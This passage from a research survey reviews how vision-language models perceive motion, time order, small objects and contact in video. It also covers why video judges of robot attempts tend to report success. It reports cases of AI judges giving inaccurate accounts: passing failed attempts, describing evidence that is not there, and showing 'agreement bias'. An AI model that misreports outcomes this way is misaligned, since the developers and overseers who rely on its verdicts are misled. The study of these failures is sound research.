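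*Which Way Did It Move?* calls this a "direction binding gap", meaning that the model encodes the direction but doesn't connect it to the right answer option. The options came in random order, so the model had to match a direction to a letter, but it also failed when it could answer freely. Its accuracy was at most 34.7% when it was asked to reason step by step about the shape's position or when a coordinate grid was added. Larger and newer models do better but still aren't reliable. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 69.5% on these simple videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.1% and GPT-4o 46.6%.

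One likely cause is a shortage of training examples that depend on the direction of motion. The group estimates that these make up at most 0.91% of LLaVA-Video's instruction data, so a model can do well on nearly all of that data without having to tell leftward motion from rightward motion.

#### A signal that peaks and fades

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, avoid probes. They run a model on a video and on its reversed copy with the same question, and measure how far apart the two internal states are at each layer:

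divergence = ‖*h*(forwards) − *h*(backwards)‖ / ‖*h*(forwards)‖

Here *h* is the vector at the last token, after the model has processed the question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, the divergence rises in the middle layers, peaks and then declines towards the output. The peak is much lower for questions unrelated to time, such as whether a week has seven days. The group then blocked the last token's access to everything earlier in the prompt, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layers around the peak hurt the correct answer most, so those layers seem to matter.

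A decline after the peak isn't necessarily a loss, because the final layers have to reduce a rich internal state to one word, and a small difference can change a yes to a no. An intervention by Shin and colleagues provides better evidence. They took the difference between the two states at the peak and added it back in the later layers, which raised average accuracy by about 1 to 3 points on three tests of temporal reasoning, without any training. When they subtracted it instead, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the order of events fell by 27.4 points, while its accuracy on naming actions barely changed. So the model relies on this signal, but restoring it recovers only a small part of the gap.

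The accounts therefore differ on where the main fault lies. Han and colleagues place it mostly in the encoder and the projector, Shin and colleagues in the later layers of the language model, and *Which Way Did It Move?* in the final step from an internal signal to a word. They studied different models and different signals, so all could be right. For example, telling whether water is flowing back into a jug takes knowledge of how the world works, unlike following a yellow circle. Nobody outside Google and OpenAI can run these analyses on Gemini or GPT models, whose weaknesses may have other causes.

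Some of the apparent weakness may also come from the wording of the answers. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between two Italian sentences that differ in one detail, for example whether a girl hands over a pizza before or right after cutting it. When Qwen2.5-VL answered with A or B, it was right 77% of the time. When the researchers instead took the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer, accuracy fell to 43%. The same change of method lowered accuracy by only two or three points on questions about places and causes. Words like "before" and "after" seem to bias the result, which can distort a measurement of how well a model follows the order of events.

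### How much of this can training fix?

Training can fix nearly all of this weakness on narrow tests. Han and colleagues combined the version of InternVideo2 that preserves time with their simple projector and a 7-billion-parameter language model. After training on about a million ordinary examples, this model judged the direction of time correctly in 50.7% of cases. When they added videos labelled as forwards or backwards, it reached 98.1%, well above the human 89.2%. The architecture mattered too, since training Qwen2.5-VL's language model and projector on the same kind of task, with its encoder unchanged, had produced no improvement.

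This is strong evidence against the idea that VLMs can't perceive time, but weaker evidence that training on one temporal skill teaches a model the others. On TVBench, a broader test of temporal reasoning, the same model's score rose only from 41.6% to 42.8%. The largest reported gain on another test, about the direction of changes, was 6.0 points, and scores on general video benchmarks hardly changed. The model can also still miss events between sampled frames. It received 16 frames per video, and in one reported example it answered wrongly because the decisive moment fell between them.

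Training on simple motion transfers somewhat better. After 100,000 synthetic videos of moving shapes, LLaVA-Video answered 99.7% of such questions correctly, but only 61.0% when cut-out photographs of objects moved over real scenes. *Which Way Did It Move?* traces the drop to a weaker internal signal. Its remedy is a second training goal, which asks a linear function to predict the object's movement from the change in the projector's output between neighbouring frames:

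loss = average of ‖(*W*δ + *b*) − *m*‖²

Here δ is the average change in a frame's vectors, and *m* is a vector of length 1 in the direction the object moved. The extra function, which is needed only during training, raised accuracy on the hardest synthetic videos to 72.5%. Average accuracy on real videos rose from 43.1% for the original model to 64.5%, although none of the added training used real footage.

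Training also improves accuracy on shuffled clips. Li and colleagues trained two small reward models on 160,000 of their constructed pairs, and accuracy on the shuffling test rose to 84.9% and 89.5%. Both models received about ten frames per clip, so ten frames contained enough evidence. The test used new prompts but the same kinds of change as the training pairs, so the models may have learned to spot the jumps that shuffling creates.

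The group then used these reward models to train a video generator. People preferred its videos slightly more often than those of a generator trained with VideoReward. But training with a reward model that can detect a wrong order doesn't necessarily improve the order of movements in the generator's videos. On the part of a standard test that checks whether movements happen in the requested order, the score fell from 19.9 before training to 17.7 with one of the new reward models and 13.8 with the other.

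### Following a person through space

Longer movements are a harder test than a single circle. *HumanMoveVQA* (Gera, Sardari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions about how a person moves and turns over the course of a video, such as how many times they changed direction or which movement followed another. Its most varied part has 786 multiple-choice questions on 11 videos from a handheld camera, each 20 to 60 seconds long. A program wrote the questions from a 3D reconstruction of the person's path, which separates the person's movement from the camera's.

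The number of options varies, so the group rescales accuracy in each of seven categories and takes the average:

score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, correctly judged whether a movement occurred 80.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. It judged the order of movements correctly 29.0% of the time, where chance is 25%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, these results are 61 and 5.

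| | Overall score | Did a movement occur? (accuracy) | Counting and distance (accuracy) | Order (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on a subset | 78.7 | 100% | 85.5% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3 | 80.4% | 28.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video | 8.5 | 60.1% | 18.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 60.1% | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.8 | 64.3% | 29.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on such questions | 37.9 | 83.9% | 70.0% | 47.0% |

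Gemini gets about half of its score without the video. It scored higher without the video on the 100 questions about order, although with so few questions the difference could be chance. Gemini received two frames per second, and few changes in a person's path are shorter than half a second, so the frame rate is unlikely to be the main reason for its weak performance. Models from late 2026 may well do better.

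Training tripled Qwen3-VL's score, with the largest gain in counting and distance. Part of that gain may come from learning the program's conventions, such as how far someone has to move before it counts as a separate movement. But the skill carries over to other footage. A version trained only on indoor recordings of two people scored 33.3 on the handheld videos, compared with 35.0 for one trained on other videos from the same collection. Order improved much less than counting, and at 47.0% the trained model is still far below the human score of 75.5%.

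## Do the models see contact, position and small objects?

Current models can usually tell which object a robot moved, but often can't tell whether two parts touched or fitted together. A shot of the whole workspace leaves few pixels for such details, and models also miss some that are clearly visible. In the hardest cases, the video may not contain the evidence.

### The right object, but did it make contact?

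In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models' accuracy depended less on the robot or the task than on the evidence needed to judge the attempt. Models usually noticed when a robot picked up the wrong object, but usually missed a gripper that closed on nothing, a grasp that slipped or an object released in the wrong place.

The clearest numbers come from the assembly dataset. Its 124 clips each show one action on a standard task board, such as aligning, twisting or pushing a part, filmed by two outside cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The 13 models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.52, and the best reached 0.60. With so few clips, the margin of error on the best score is about 0.09, so even that model may be little better than chance (0.50).

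The broader claim about contact has weaker support. The group looked through a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol, and it didn't count failures by type because the datasets classify them differently. Assembly may also be hard for other reasons, such as requiring knowledge of the board.

One dataset, RoboFAC, seems to show the opposite. Its failures are all physical errors (bad grasps and objects in the wrong position or orientation), yet the leading models did best on it. But the staged mistakes may have been large enough to see easily, so the size of the visible difference may matter more than the type of failure.

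The group also read the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B wrote before its verdicts. In one attempt, a robot had to put grapes in a box, but its jaws never closed. The grapes appear to be between the jaws in one camera view, but the other two views show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and concluded that the gripper held the grapes. Higher resolution would probably not have helped, because the evidence was already visible in two views. In another attempt, Gemma judged that a bolt had been inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

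### How many tokens cover a peg?

For smaller parts, the number of pixels does become a problem. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a peg 8 mm wide and 50 mm long has to go into a hole 8.1 mm wide and 25 mm deep. The peg counts as inserted when it is within 1 mm of the bottom.

Suppose a camera with 640 × 480 pixels films this task in a workspace one metre wide. At Qwen3-VL's 32 × 32 pixels per visual token, the image becomes 20 × 15 = 300 tokens, each covering a square of about 5 cm. The peg's share is

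5.1 × 32 pixels / (32 × 32 pixels per token) ≈ 0.16 tokens

The opening of the hole is about five pixels across and covers only 0.02 of a token's area. Together, the peg and hole cover less than a fifth of one token's area, although they may straddle two or more tokens.

| | Whole workspace, 1 m wide | Close-up, 20 cm wide |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per millimetre | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| Size of the peg in pixels | 5 × 32 | 26 × 160 |
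| Area of the peg in visual tokens | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| Peg stuck 3 mm into the hole: distance from correct position | 14 pixels | 70 pixels |
| Peg stuck 2 mm above the bottom: distance from correct position | 1.3 pixels | 6.4 pixels |

These figures ignore perspective and assume a side view. A peg that gets stuck near the top of the hole is noticeable in the wide shot, but one that stops 2 mm short is out of place by about one pixel. A person would also have trouble seeing that difference in the same image.

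Video settings can reduce the detail further. Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use about 70 tokens per video frame by default, compared with 1,120 for a still image, according to Google's developer page *Media resolution*. If 70 tokens divided the workspace evenly, each would cover a square about 10 cm wide. The high setting uses 280 tokens per frame. Gemma 4 supports budgets from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

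#### What survives inside a token

A detail that takes up a small share of a token isn't necessarily lost, because one token can hold a lot of information. *ResVision* (2026) tests how much detail survives in Qwen3.8, a newer model with the same block size.

One test used pairs of fine striped patterns, each light where the other was dark, with two stripe cycles per token. The cosine distance between the two patterns' vectors was 1.42 early in the encoder but only 0.07 in the final tokens, so the encoder had removed most of the difference.

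A second test used 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A linear probe recovered the correct number from the visual tokens every time. The language model was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, but only 27% of the time with ten and never with twelve or more. The encoder preserved the count, but the language model failed to use it, much as LLaVA-Video's did with the direction of motion.

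Enlarging an image can therefore help. In one photograph, a shoe has four white stripes, but the model counted three. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph four times, it counted four. Enlarging added no new evidence, but it spread the stripes over eight tokens instead of two.

### Does it help to crop the video?

If the wide view were the main problem, cropping the video to the decisive spot should fix many errors. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Flash in two steps:

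1. A localiser sees four frames from the attempt and the task instruction, and draws one rectangle around the region that settles whether the attempt worked. It doesn't know the outcome, so the rectangle can't give the answer away.
2. The judge receives the video cropped to that rectangle, with the same prompt, number of frames and other settings as before. Video from wrist cameras and other moving cameras stays whole.

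With the crop, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Across 2,166 attempts, the crop corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. An imbalance this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0015), but the net gain is only 63 verdicts.

About a third of the average gain came from one simulated dataset, SimplerEnv, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.693 to 0.800. It rose 7 points on RoboArena but fell 4.5 points on PhAIL and 4 on a set of edited household recordings. On assembly, accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591, as 12 verdicts were corrected but 9 that had been right became wrong.

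Some of the changed verdicts may have little to do with the crop, because Gemini's verdicts on difficult clips seem unstable. With the full frame, it caught 12 of the 30 scripted kitchen failures in the main comparison and 17 in this experiment, which used more deterministic settings.

The group then kept Gemini's rectangles, used Gemma as the judge and varied how it displayed the region:

| What Gemma received | Mean balanced accuracy | Assembly only |
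|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 0.768 | 0.608 |
| Full frame, blacked out outside the rectangle | 0.784 | 0.652 |
| Crop at its original size | 0.787 | 0.634 |
| Crop enlarged to the size of the full frame | 0.774 | 0.617 |

Blacking out the background helped almost as much as cropping, although it left the object the same size. Cropping helped less when the crop was enlarged. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than showing more detail. On assembly, the methods differ by only a few clips, so their order could be due to chance.

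The crop removed only about a tenth of Gemini's average error. This suggests that most of the remaining errors have other causes, such as how the model interprets the region or what the camera recorded. A better localiser might increase the gain somewhat. Gemma's mean was 0.775 when it drew the rectangles itself and 0.787 when Gemini drew them.

### Small objects in long videos

Cropping helped far more when people chose the region. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has 500 difficult questions about 138 videos, including sports, driving and everyday life. The videos last 11 minutes on average, and the answer may depend on a jersey number visible for a moment. For most questions, annotators marked when the evidence appears and drew boxes around it.

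| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full video | 17.0% |
| Full video, with the times and boxes described in text | 23.6% |
| Only the relevant parts of the video | 21.6% |
| The relevant parts, with crops of the key regions | 41.2% |

The group controlled the total number of visual tokens when comparing the full video with the shorter and cropped versions, so cropping gave the model more tokens for the same object. The boxes also show which objects matter, and working that out is part of answering a counting question. But the text hints contained the same locations and helped much less, so the closer view probably accounts for much of the gain.

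These results are consistent with FailBench. Finding a brief detail in 11 minutes of video is much harder than finding a gripper in a short clip, so a correct crop helps more in the long video. Even with the crops, Gemini 3 Pro answered most questions incorrectly.

The group also gave 50 randomly chosen questions to 20 people who had not worked on the benchmark. They answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 22.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

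| Ability | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Human lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing small objects | 70.4% | 0.0% | 70.4 |
| Counting | 64.4% | 12.0% | 52.4 |
| Spatial orientation | 64.4% | 20.0% | 44.4 |
| World knowledge | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| Tracking objects | 63.5% | 42.9% | 20.6 |
| Understanding sound | 42.0% | 50.0% | −8.0 |

People outperform the models most on small objects, counting and orientation, all of which a video judge may need. The size of each lead is uncertain because each ability was tested with few questions. For example, the published percentages suggest there were about 17 questions on small objects. Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on those, but 11.7% on all the small-object questions in the full benchmark.

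The comparison also favours people in two ways. They could search and replay the video, and typically took about an hour to answer ten questions. The annotators could query Gemini while writing the questions, which helped them find its weaknesses. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

Newer models do somewhat better. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 24.8% of all 500 questions correctly, compared with 17.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. When it was given the times and boxes as text, it reached 40.0%.

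### Is the evidence in the picture at all?

A camera can show a plug in a socket without showing whether it is fully in. The gripper's fingers may hide the contact, and pressure is often invisible.

Robots do much better at tasks that depend on contact when they have force and touch sensors as well as vision. In *ContactDP* (2026), a trained policy plugged in three versions of a connector. It succeeded in 40.0% to 70.4% of attempts with vision alone, 87.4% to 93.2% with force readings added, and 95.8% to 100% with touch sensors as well.

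Shan and colleagues gave force and touch signals to a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra. The model uses camera images and sensor readings to choose a short movement, then checks the result. Between its decisions, a separate controller reacts to force within a fraction of a second. The system fully inserted connectors of 15 types in 136 of 150 attempts. The group counted an insertion only when the connector reached its mechanical limit, not when it merely looked complete on camera.

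In simulation, the group hid the force readings from GPT-6 Astra but let the controller keep using them:

| Task | With force readings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wipe a table | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Write a word | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Tip a box upright | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With ten attempts per task, the difference for the peg could easily be chance, but the robot succeeded in different ways. With force readings, seven of the eight successful insertions happened while the model was aligning the peg. Without them, all seven successes depended on a final hard push that the instructions prescribed. In three wiping attempts without force readings, the robot hardly pressed on the table, a fault that is difficult to see in an image. The box task didn't require force readings, probably because the box's tilt is easy to see.

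These results show that force readings help a model choose its next movement. They don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would judge a finished attempt from video, because the group never tested that. Control is harder than judging in one respect, since the robot has to correct small errors while the parts are touching, while a judge may only need to see that the plug is still sticking out. A direct test would give people and models the same recordings, with and without the force readings, and compare their verdicts with the true outcome.

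The failures do show how a camera can miss details the model needs. A Micro USB plug filled only a few pixels, and the image was too blurry for the model to tell whether the plug was touching the right surface or had jammed. In other cases, the fingers hid a small plug from the remaining cameras.

Force readings can also be misleading. One HDMI socket had a second metal edge deep inside, hidden from every camera. A plug that caught on this edge halfway in produced the same force as a fully inserted one. An image could show that the plug wasn't fully inserted if part of its metal was still visible, but not if the gripper's fingers covered that part.

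## Why do models tend to report success?

Many video judges answer "success" when a recording leaves the outcome unclear. Two explanations for this success bias have some experimental support: models learn from too few failures, and the instruction indicates what to expect. Artificial failures and progress labels may also contribute, but the evidence is indirect. However, some detectors answer "failure" to nearly everything, and a model's default answer can change with the form of the question.

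### What the bias looks like

Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B-it's reasoning on FailBench clips it had got wrong often mentioned the decisive detail, but the model passed the attempt anyway. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. After a failed attempt at stacking, the reasoning concluded that there was no reason to believe the robot had failed. In both cases, the model assumed success unless it found proof of failure.

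Gemma sometimes described things that hadn't happened. In one kitchen recording, the robot drops an apple after about a minute and the bowl stays empty until the end. When Gemma checked its own answer, it reported that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. It also marked an attempt as successful even though the bowl was upside down the whole time.

This informal reading doesn't show how common each pattern is. The group did measure the length of Gemma's reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong verdicts and 1,464 for right ones, so the wrong verdicts didn't generally follow shorter reasoning. But the longer reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors, because an unclear clip could produce both. To find out whether more reasoning helps, researchers would have to vary its length on the same clips.

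Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found the same tendency beyond robotics and called it "agreement bias". They had models from more than 13 families judge agents that used websites, operated a desktop computer or controlled a simulated robot arm. In the worst cases, the judges caught only half of the failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 prompt designs and was stronger when the judge had to give a yes-or-no verdict. Longer reasoning didn't remove it, and majority votes helped little because the judges tended to err in the same direction. The judges also passed flawed work by agents built on other models, so they weren't just favouring their own output.

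Progress scores can also be too generous. Tian and colleagues saw rewards keep rising while a robot spilled nuts. The newest models still make such mistakes. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows failed attempts to which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon gave too much credit, though these are examples and not an error rate. In another recording from the paper, a robot has to press the Enter key but only holds its gripper close to it. A plainly prompted VLM gave both this attempt and the successful one high scores.

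### Detectors that nearly always answer "failure"

Two of the fine-tuned detectors in FailBench have the opposite bias and tend to report failure. On its home dataset, RoboFAC-7B correctly labelled all 30 failures, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. ViFailback-8B behaved similarly across the benchmark. The two models' errors overlapped by 82%, compared with 28% for an average pair of models, because both mislabelled nearly the same successes.

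Their developers' own tests could easily hide this. RoboFAC's test set contains 960 failures and 244 successes, so a detector that always answers "failure" would be 79.7% accurate, while RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy is 80.6%. In ViFailback's test set, 445 of 500 recordings are failures, so the same detector would be 89% accurate.

The training sets probably had a similar mix, so these detectors may simply have learned which answer was more common. That would fit the idea that success bias comes from training data with too many successes.

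A judge's bias can also change direction between datasets. RoboReward 8B missed all 30 scripted kitchen failures in FailBench. But over the whole benchmark, most of its errors were rejected successes, since they overlapped by 54% with RoboFAC-7B's errors, which were nearly all of that kind.

### Do models learn from too few failures?

Failures are common in robotics but scarce in recordings of people controlling robots, which make up much of the public data. The pools from which Navasardyan and colleagues drew FailBench show the difference:

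| Source | Who or what controlled the robot | Failures | Successes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RH20T | a person | 838 | 11,633 | 7% |
| REASSEMBLE (the assembly tasks) | a person | 516 | 4,035 | 11% |
| SimplerEnv | policies, in simulation | 1,041 | 1,669 | 38% |
| ArmnetBench (its most successful policy only) | a policy | 174 | 171 | 50% |
| PhAIL | a policy | 493 | 31 | 94% |

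Tian and colleagues give two reasons why failure data is scarce. Collecting failures takes time and can damage the robot. Most developers also train policies to imitate demonstrations, so they filter out the bad ones before releasing the data. Developers of text models can get bad examples more easily because bad text is abundant and easy to produce.

Bayes' rule shows how an imbalance could turn into a bias:

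odds of success given the video = P(video if success) / P(video if failure) × odds of success before watching

In RH20T, the odds of success before watching the video are 11,633 to 838, or about 14 to 1. Suppose a blurry final image is three times as likely after a failure as after a success. A judge that has learned RH20T's odds would put the odds of success at 14/3 ≈ 4.7, or a probability of 82%. If half of all attempts fail, the same image should leave a probability of only 25%. The 82% estimate is correct for RH20T, but a judge that keeps using RH20T's odds will be biased towards reporting success when it evaluates a policy that often fails.

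Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Tian and colleagues added recordings of real failures to a judge's prompt, which improved its agreement with people and reduced harmful false positives. A similar bias appears in models that generate video. *MiraBench* (2026) reports that the generator Wan2.2, when prompted to show a robot grasping a milk carton and failing to lift it, produced a realistic video of the robot lifting the carton. The paper attributes this to training on mostly successful recordings. That explanation is reasonable, but the example doesn't test it, and generating a video is a different task from judging one.

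Chen tried to correct the imbalance when training RoboJev by giving the rarer outcome more weight within each source that had both successes and failures. Given the same images, RoboJev had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on the familiar SO-101 arm, compared with 88.1% for the original model. On other labs and robots, balanced accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.2%. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable there, with an average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the SO-101. Chen had no version without the balancing, so its contribution is unknown, but the results suggest that correcting the odds for one collection of recordings doesn't correct them everywhere.

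Andrade and colleagues also found a bias towards reporting success in judges of web and desktop agents, so a shortage of robot failures in the training data can't explain all of it. General training data might also favour successful outcomes, but none of these studies measured that.

### Are artificial failures a poor substitute?

Developers who lack examples of failure often create them from recordings of success by cutting a recording short, shuffling its frames or pairing it with the wrong instruction. Tian and colleagues argue that such examples don't represent how robots fail in operation, where one mistake leads to the next. For instance, a gripper may push a cup slightly to one side, then miss the next grasp and knock the cup over, a sequence that shuffling the frames of a successful grasp doesn't produce.

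An artificial failure can also have the wrong label. Chen used shortened recordings as failures but gave them half the usual weight in training, because a recording that stops early may still satisfy a simple instruction. For example, a robot that has lifted a cup but not yet put it on a shelf has completed "pick up the cup".

FailBench offers some indirect evidence. Natural failures were harder for its leading models than staged or constructed ones. Guardian, a detector with its own collection of constructed and natural failures, scored 0.85 on edited household recordings from that collection. But some of what it learned didn't carry over to the 11 datasets from other sources, where it averaged 0.60, compared with 0.64 for its base model.

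None of this evidence isolates the effect of the editing. Guardian also did well on the natural failures in its own collection, scoring 0.74, so familiar scenes and cameras may matter more than how the failures came about. A direct test would train one copy of a model on edited failures and another on the same number of natural failures of the same tasks, then compare how many new failures each copy mistakes for successes.

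### Do progress labels reward the passage of time?

Models that score progress often learn from labels that nobody assigned by hand. ReWiND, one of the three reward models that Tian and colleagues tested, learns by minimising

loss = Σ (*r*ₜ − *t*/*T*)² + (*r*ₜ⁻)²

Here *r*ₜ is the predicted reward at frame *t* of a successful recording with *T* frames, and *r*ₜ⁻ is the prediction for an artificially disturbed version. The target for a frame halfway through a successful recording is 0.5, whatever the robot is doing, so if the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the target rises even during the drop.

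A model can therefore do well on the first term by learning what usually appears late in a recording, such as a gripper close to its destination. A robot that spills half the nuts it is carrying to a plate also ends up close to its destination. The second term should discourage this shortcut, but only to the extent that the disturbed recordings resemble real mistakes. Tian and colleagues make a similar criticism of Dopamine, whose automatically constructed labels reward "getting there" regardless of how well the robot did it.

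This could explain part of the bias in models trained on such labels. It can't be the general cause, because rewards from GVL, which uses prompting and no training on progress labels, also rose during the spill.

### Does the instruction tell the model what to expect?

An instruction such as "unfold the shirt" describes the intended outcome, so a judge may look for signs of it. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 that instruction with a video of a robot folding a shirt, and asked for a reward at each time step. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measured the average pixel difference between neighbouring frames and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. The program rewards any movement, so a robot that knocked the shirt off the table would also score well.

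Memmel and colleagues attribute models' tendency to report success to training on human feedback, which can make models less likely to contradict a user. Andrade and colleagues suggest the same cause, along with limits in how models retrieve what they learned in pretraining. Neither group compared a model before and after training on human feedback, so its role is only plausible. GPT-5.3 may also just have produced its list of numbers in the easiest way.

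There is better evidence that judges give credit for tasks the robot never attempted. Memmel and colleagues paired videos of some tasks with the instructions for others, and a good judge should give these pairs no reward. The existing methods that use a general VLM without extra training couldn't reliably tell them from correct pairs. Models with extra training on robot rewards did better, which also supports the training-data explanation. However, RoboReward's training had included mismatched instructions of this kind.

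The group also tested splitting the judgement into two steps, one that describes the video without access to the instruction and another that scores the description. They measured performance with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the judge puts the attempts in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, hiding the instruction lowered τ from 0.49 to 0.34, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered for the task. When the describing step also received a list of the objects in the scene, τ rose to 0.55. This gives the explanation some support, but the list itself may have produced part of the gain.

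### Verdicts that change with the wording

If the instruction influences the verdict, rewording the instruction might change the verdict too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. For example, "Put the cup on the plate" might become "place the mug on the dish" or "make sure the cup ends up on the plate". They verified that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so the score should stay the same.

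Rewording alone often changed the verdict on the same recording, and could change it from failure to success. Scores varied more as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably help, but reward models trained on recordings of robots were much more stable.

Instability and success bias may be related, because both matter most when the video settles little. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule turns into a sum, and the wording can enter as one more term:

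log-odds of success = evidence from the video + default + effect of the wording

The judge answers "success" if the total is above zero. RH20T's odds of 14 to 1 correspond to a default of about +2.6. If the evidence against success is −3, the total is −0.4 and the verdict is "failure". A wording that adds 0.5 changes it to "success". With stronger evidence, say −8, neither the default nor the wording would change the verdict. This is only a simple model of a judge, but it shows how poor use of the visual evidence alone could produce both the tendency to report success and the sensitivity to wording.

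### Does the verdict change for the right reason?

A judge that always answers "success" is stable without having any skill, so a useful test has to check that the verdict changes when the outcome does. *GridWM-Judge* does this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square, picks up keys and opens doors. The simulator records the true state, so the actual outcome is known.

A planning program produces a successful attempt. The benchmark then changes one thing in the world, such as the position of the goal, and repeats the same actions so that the attempt fails. It also presents an unchanged attempt in different ways, for instance by adding visual noise, showing the numbered frames in reverse order or rewording the prompt.

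Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, expanded the benchmark in November 2026 and named the underlying principle state-conditional invariance:

*Ŷ* ⊥ Φ | *S*

*Ŷ* is the verdict, Φ is the presentation and *S* is what happened. The formula means that once *S* is fixed, the verdict shouldn't depend on Φ. A judge that always gives the same answer satisfies this, so the group also measures how often a judge both accepts a success and rejects its matching failure. On this pair score, a constant answer gets 0% and a coin toss averages 25%.

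In one test, each judge received the key frames either combined into one image or as separate images:

| Judge | Successes accepted (combined / separate) | Pairs judged correctly (combined / separate) | Same verdict in both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% / 6% | 6% / 6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% / 12% | 6% / 12% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% / 67% | 67% / 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 28% / 78% | 22% / 72% | 71% |
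| Qwen3-32B | 100% / 67% | 0% / 0% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent because it rejected almost everything. Qwen3-32B accepted every success in the combined format but never distinguished a success from its matching failure. Each format had at most 18 pairs, so one pair changes a score by about 6 points. The two formats also used slightly different prompts, which may explain some of the changes in verdict.

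The default answer depended heavily on the task. In a second test, the judge had to work out the goal from an example of a successful attempt. GPT-5.4 now accepted 9 of 12 successes, while Qwen3-32B accepted none. On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4's pair score was 32%, somewhat better than random guessing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 9%. Some of the grid worlds differed between the two tests, but the results make it hard to call a model generally biased towards success or failure.

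#### Better prediction without more stability

In the original benchmark, VLMs that were better at predicting the effects of actions weren't reliably more stable judges. The prediction test showed 13 models a grid and an action, then asked which of four images came next. When the order or appearance of the frames changed, the better predictors were sometimes less stable. The proposed explanation is that weaker models keep giving their default verdict, while stronger ones try to follow the events, so the changes affect their verdicts more.

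The constant verdicts in the table fit this explanation, but the correlation may mean little because models are very poor at the prediction task. The ten models in the November version chose the right image 17.5% to 28.2% of the time, where chance is 25%. If the original 13 were similar, even the better predictors were hardly better than guessing.

The effect of presentation on accuracy is also somewhat unclear. In the November version, reversing the frames changed whether a verdict was correct in 21% of 1,080 comparisons, and adding visual noise did so in 12%. Many of these changes turned a wrong verdict into a right one, so average accuracy fell by only 4 points with reversed frames and rose by 1.5 with noise. None of the 180 separate comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

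#### What happens when the judge knows the state

Zhang and colleagues also tested two models with the images replaced by a written record of the state, which left out the goal and the outcome. This removes most of the difficulty of seeing what happened. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's pair score rose from 47% to 77% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 93%. Part of the improvement came from understanding the task better. GPT-5.4 identified the goal correctly 41% of the time from images and 91% from the written record.

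Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 39% of the successes with images alone but accepted all of them with the written record. It therefore defaulted to "failure" when uncertain, whereas Gemma defaulted to "success" in FailBench, and this default mattered far less once Gemini had clear evidence. It is uncertain whether the same would hold for robots, because a written record can fully describe a grid but not a kitchen.

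## What happens when an agent is trained on a flawed video judge?

An agent can learn well from a judge that makes many mistakes, if the mistakes don't depend on how the agent behaves. But when the judge regularly gives one kind of failure a high score, training makes that failure more common. This can happen even while the agent's success rate rises.

### When errors only slow learning

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for "success" and 0 for "failure". Whatever the agent does, the judge passes a share *a* of the failures (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share *b* of the successes (its false-negative rate). A policy that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts then earns on average

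expected reward = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, policies with success rates of 10%, 50% and 90% earn 0.26, 0.50 and 0.74. The errors shrink the differences in reward between policies but don't change their order, as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. At 1, every policy earns the same, and above 1, the policy that fails most often earns the most.

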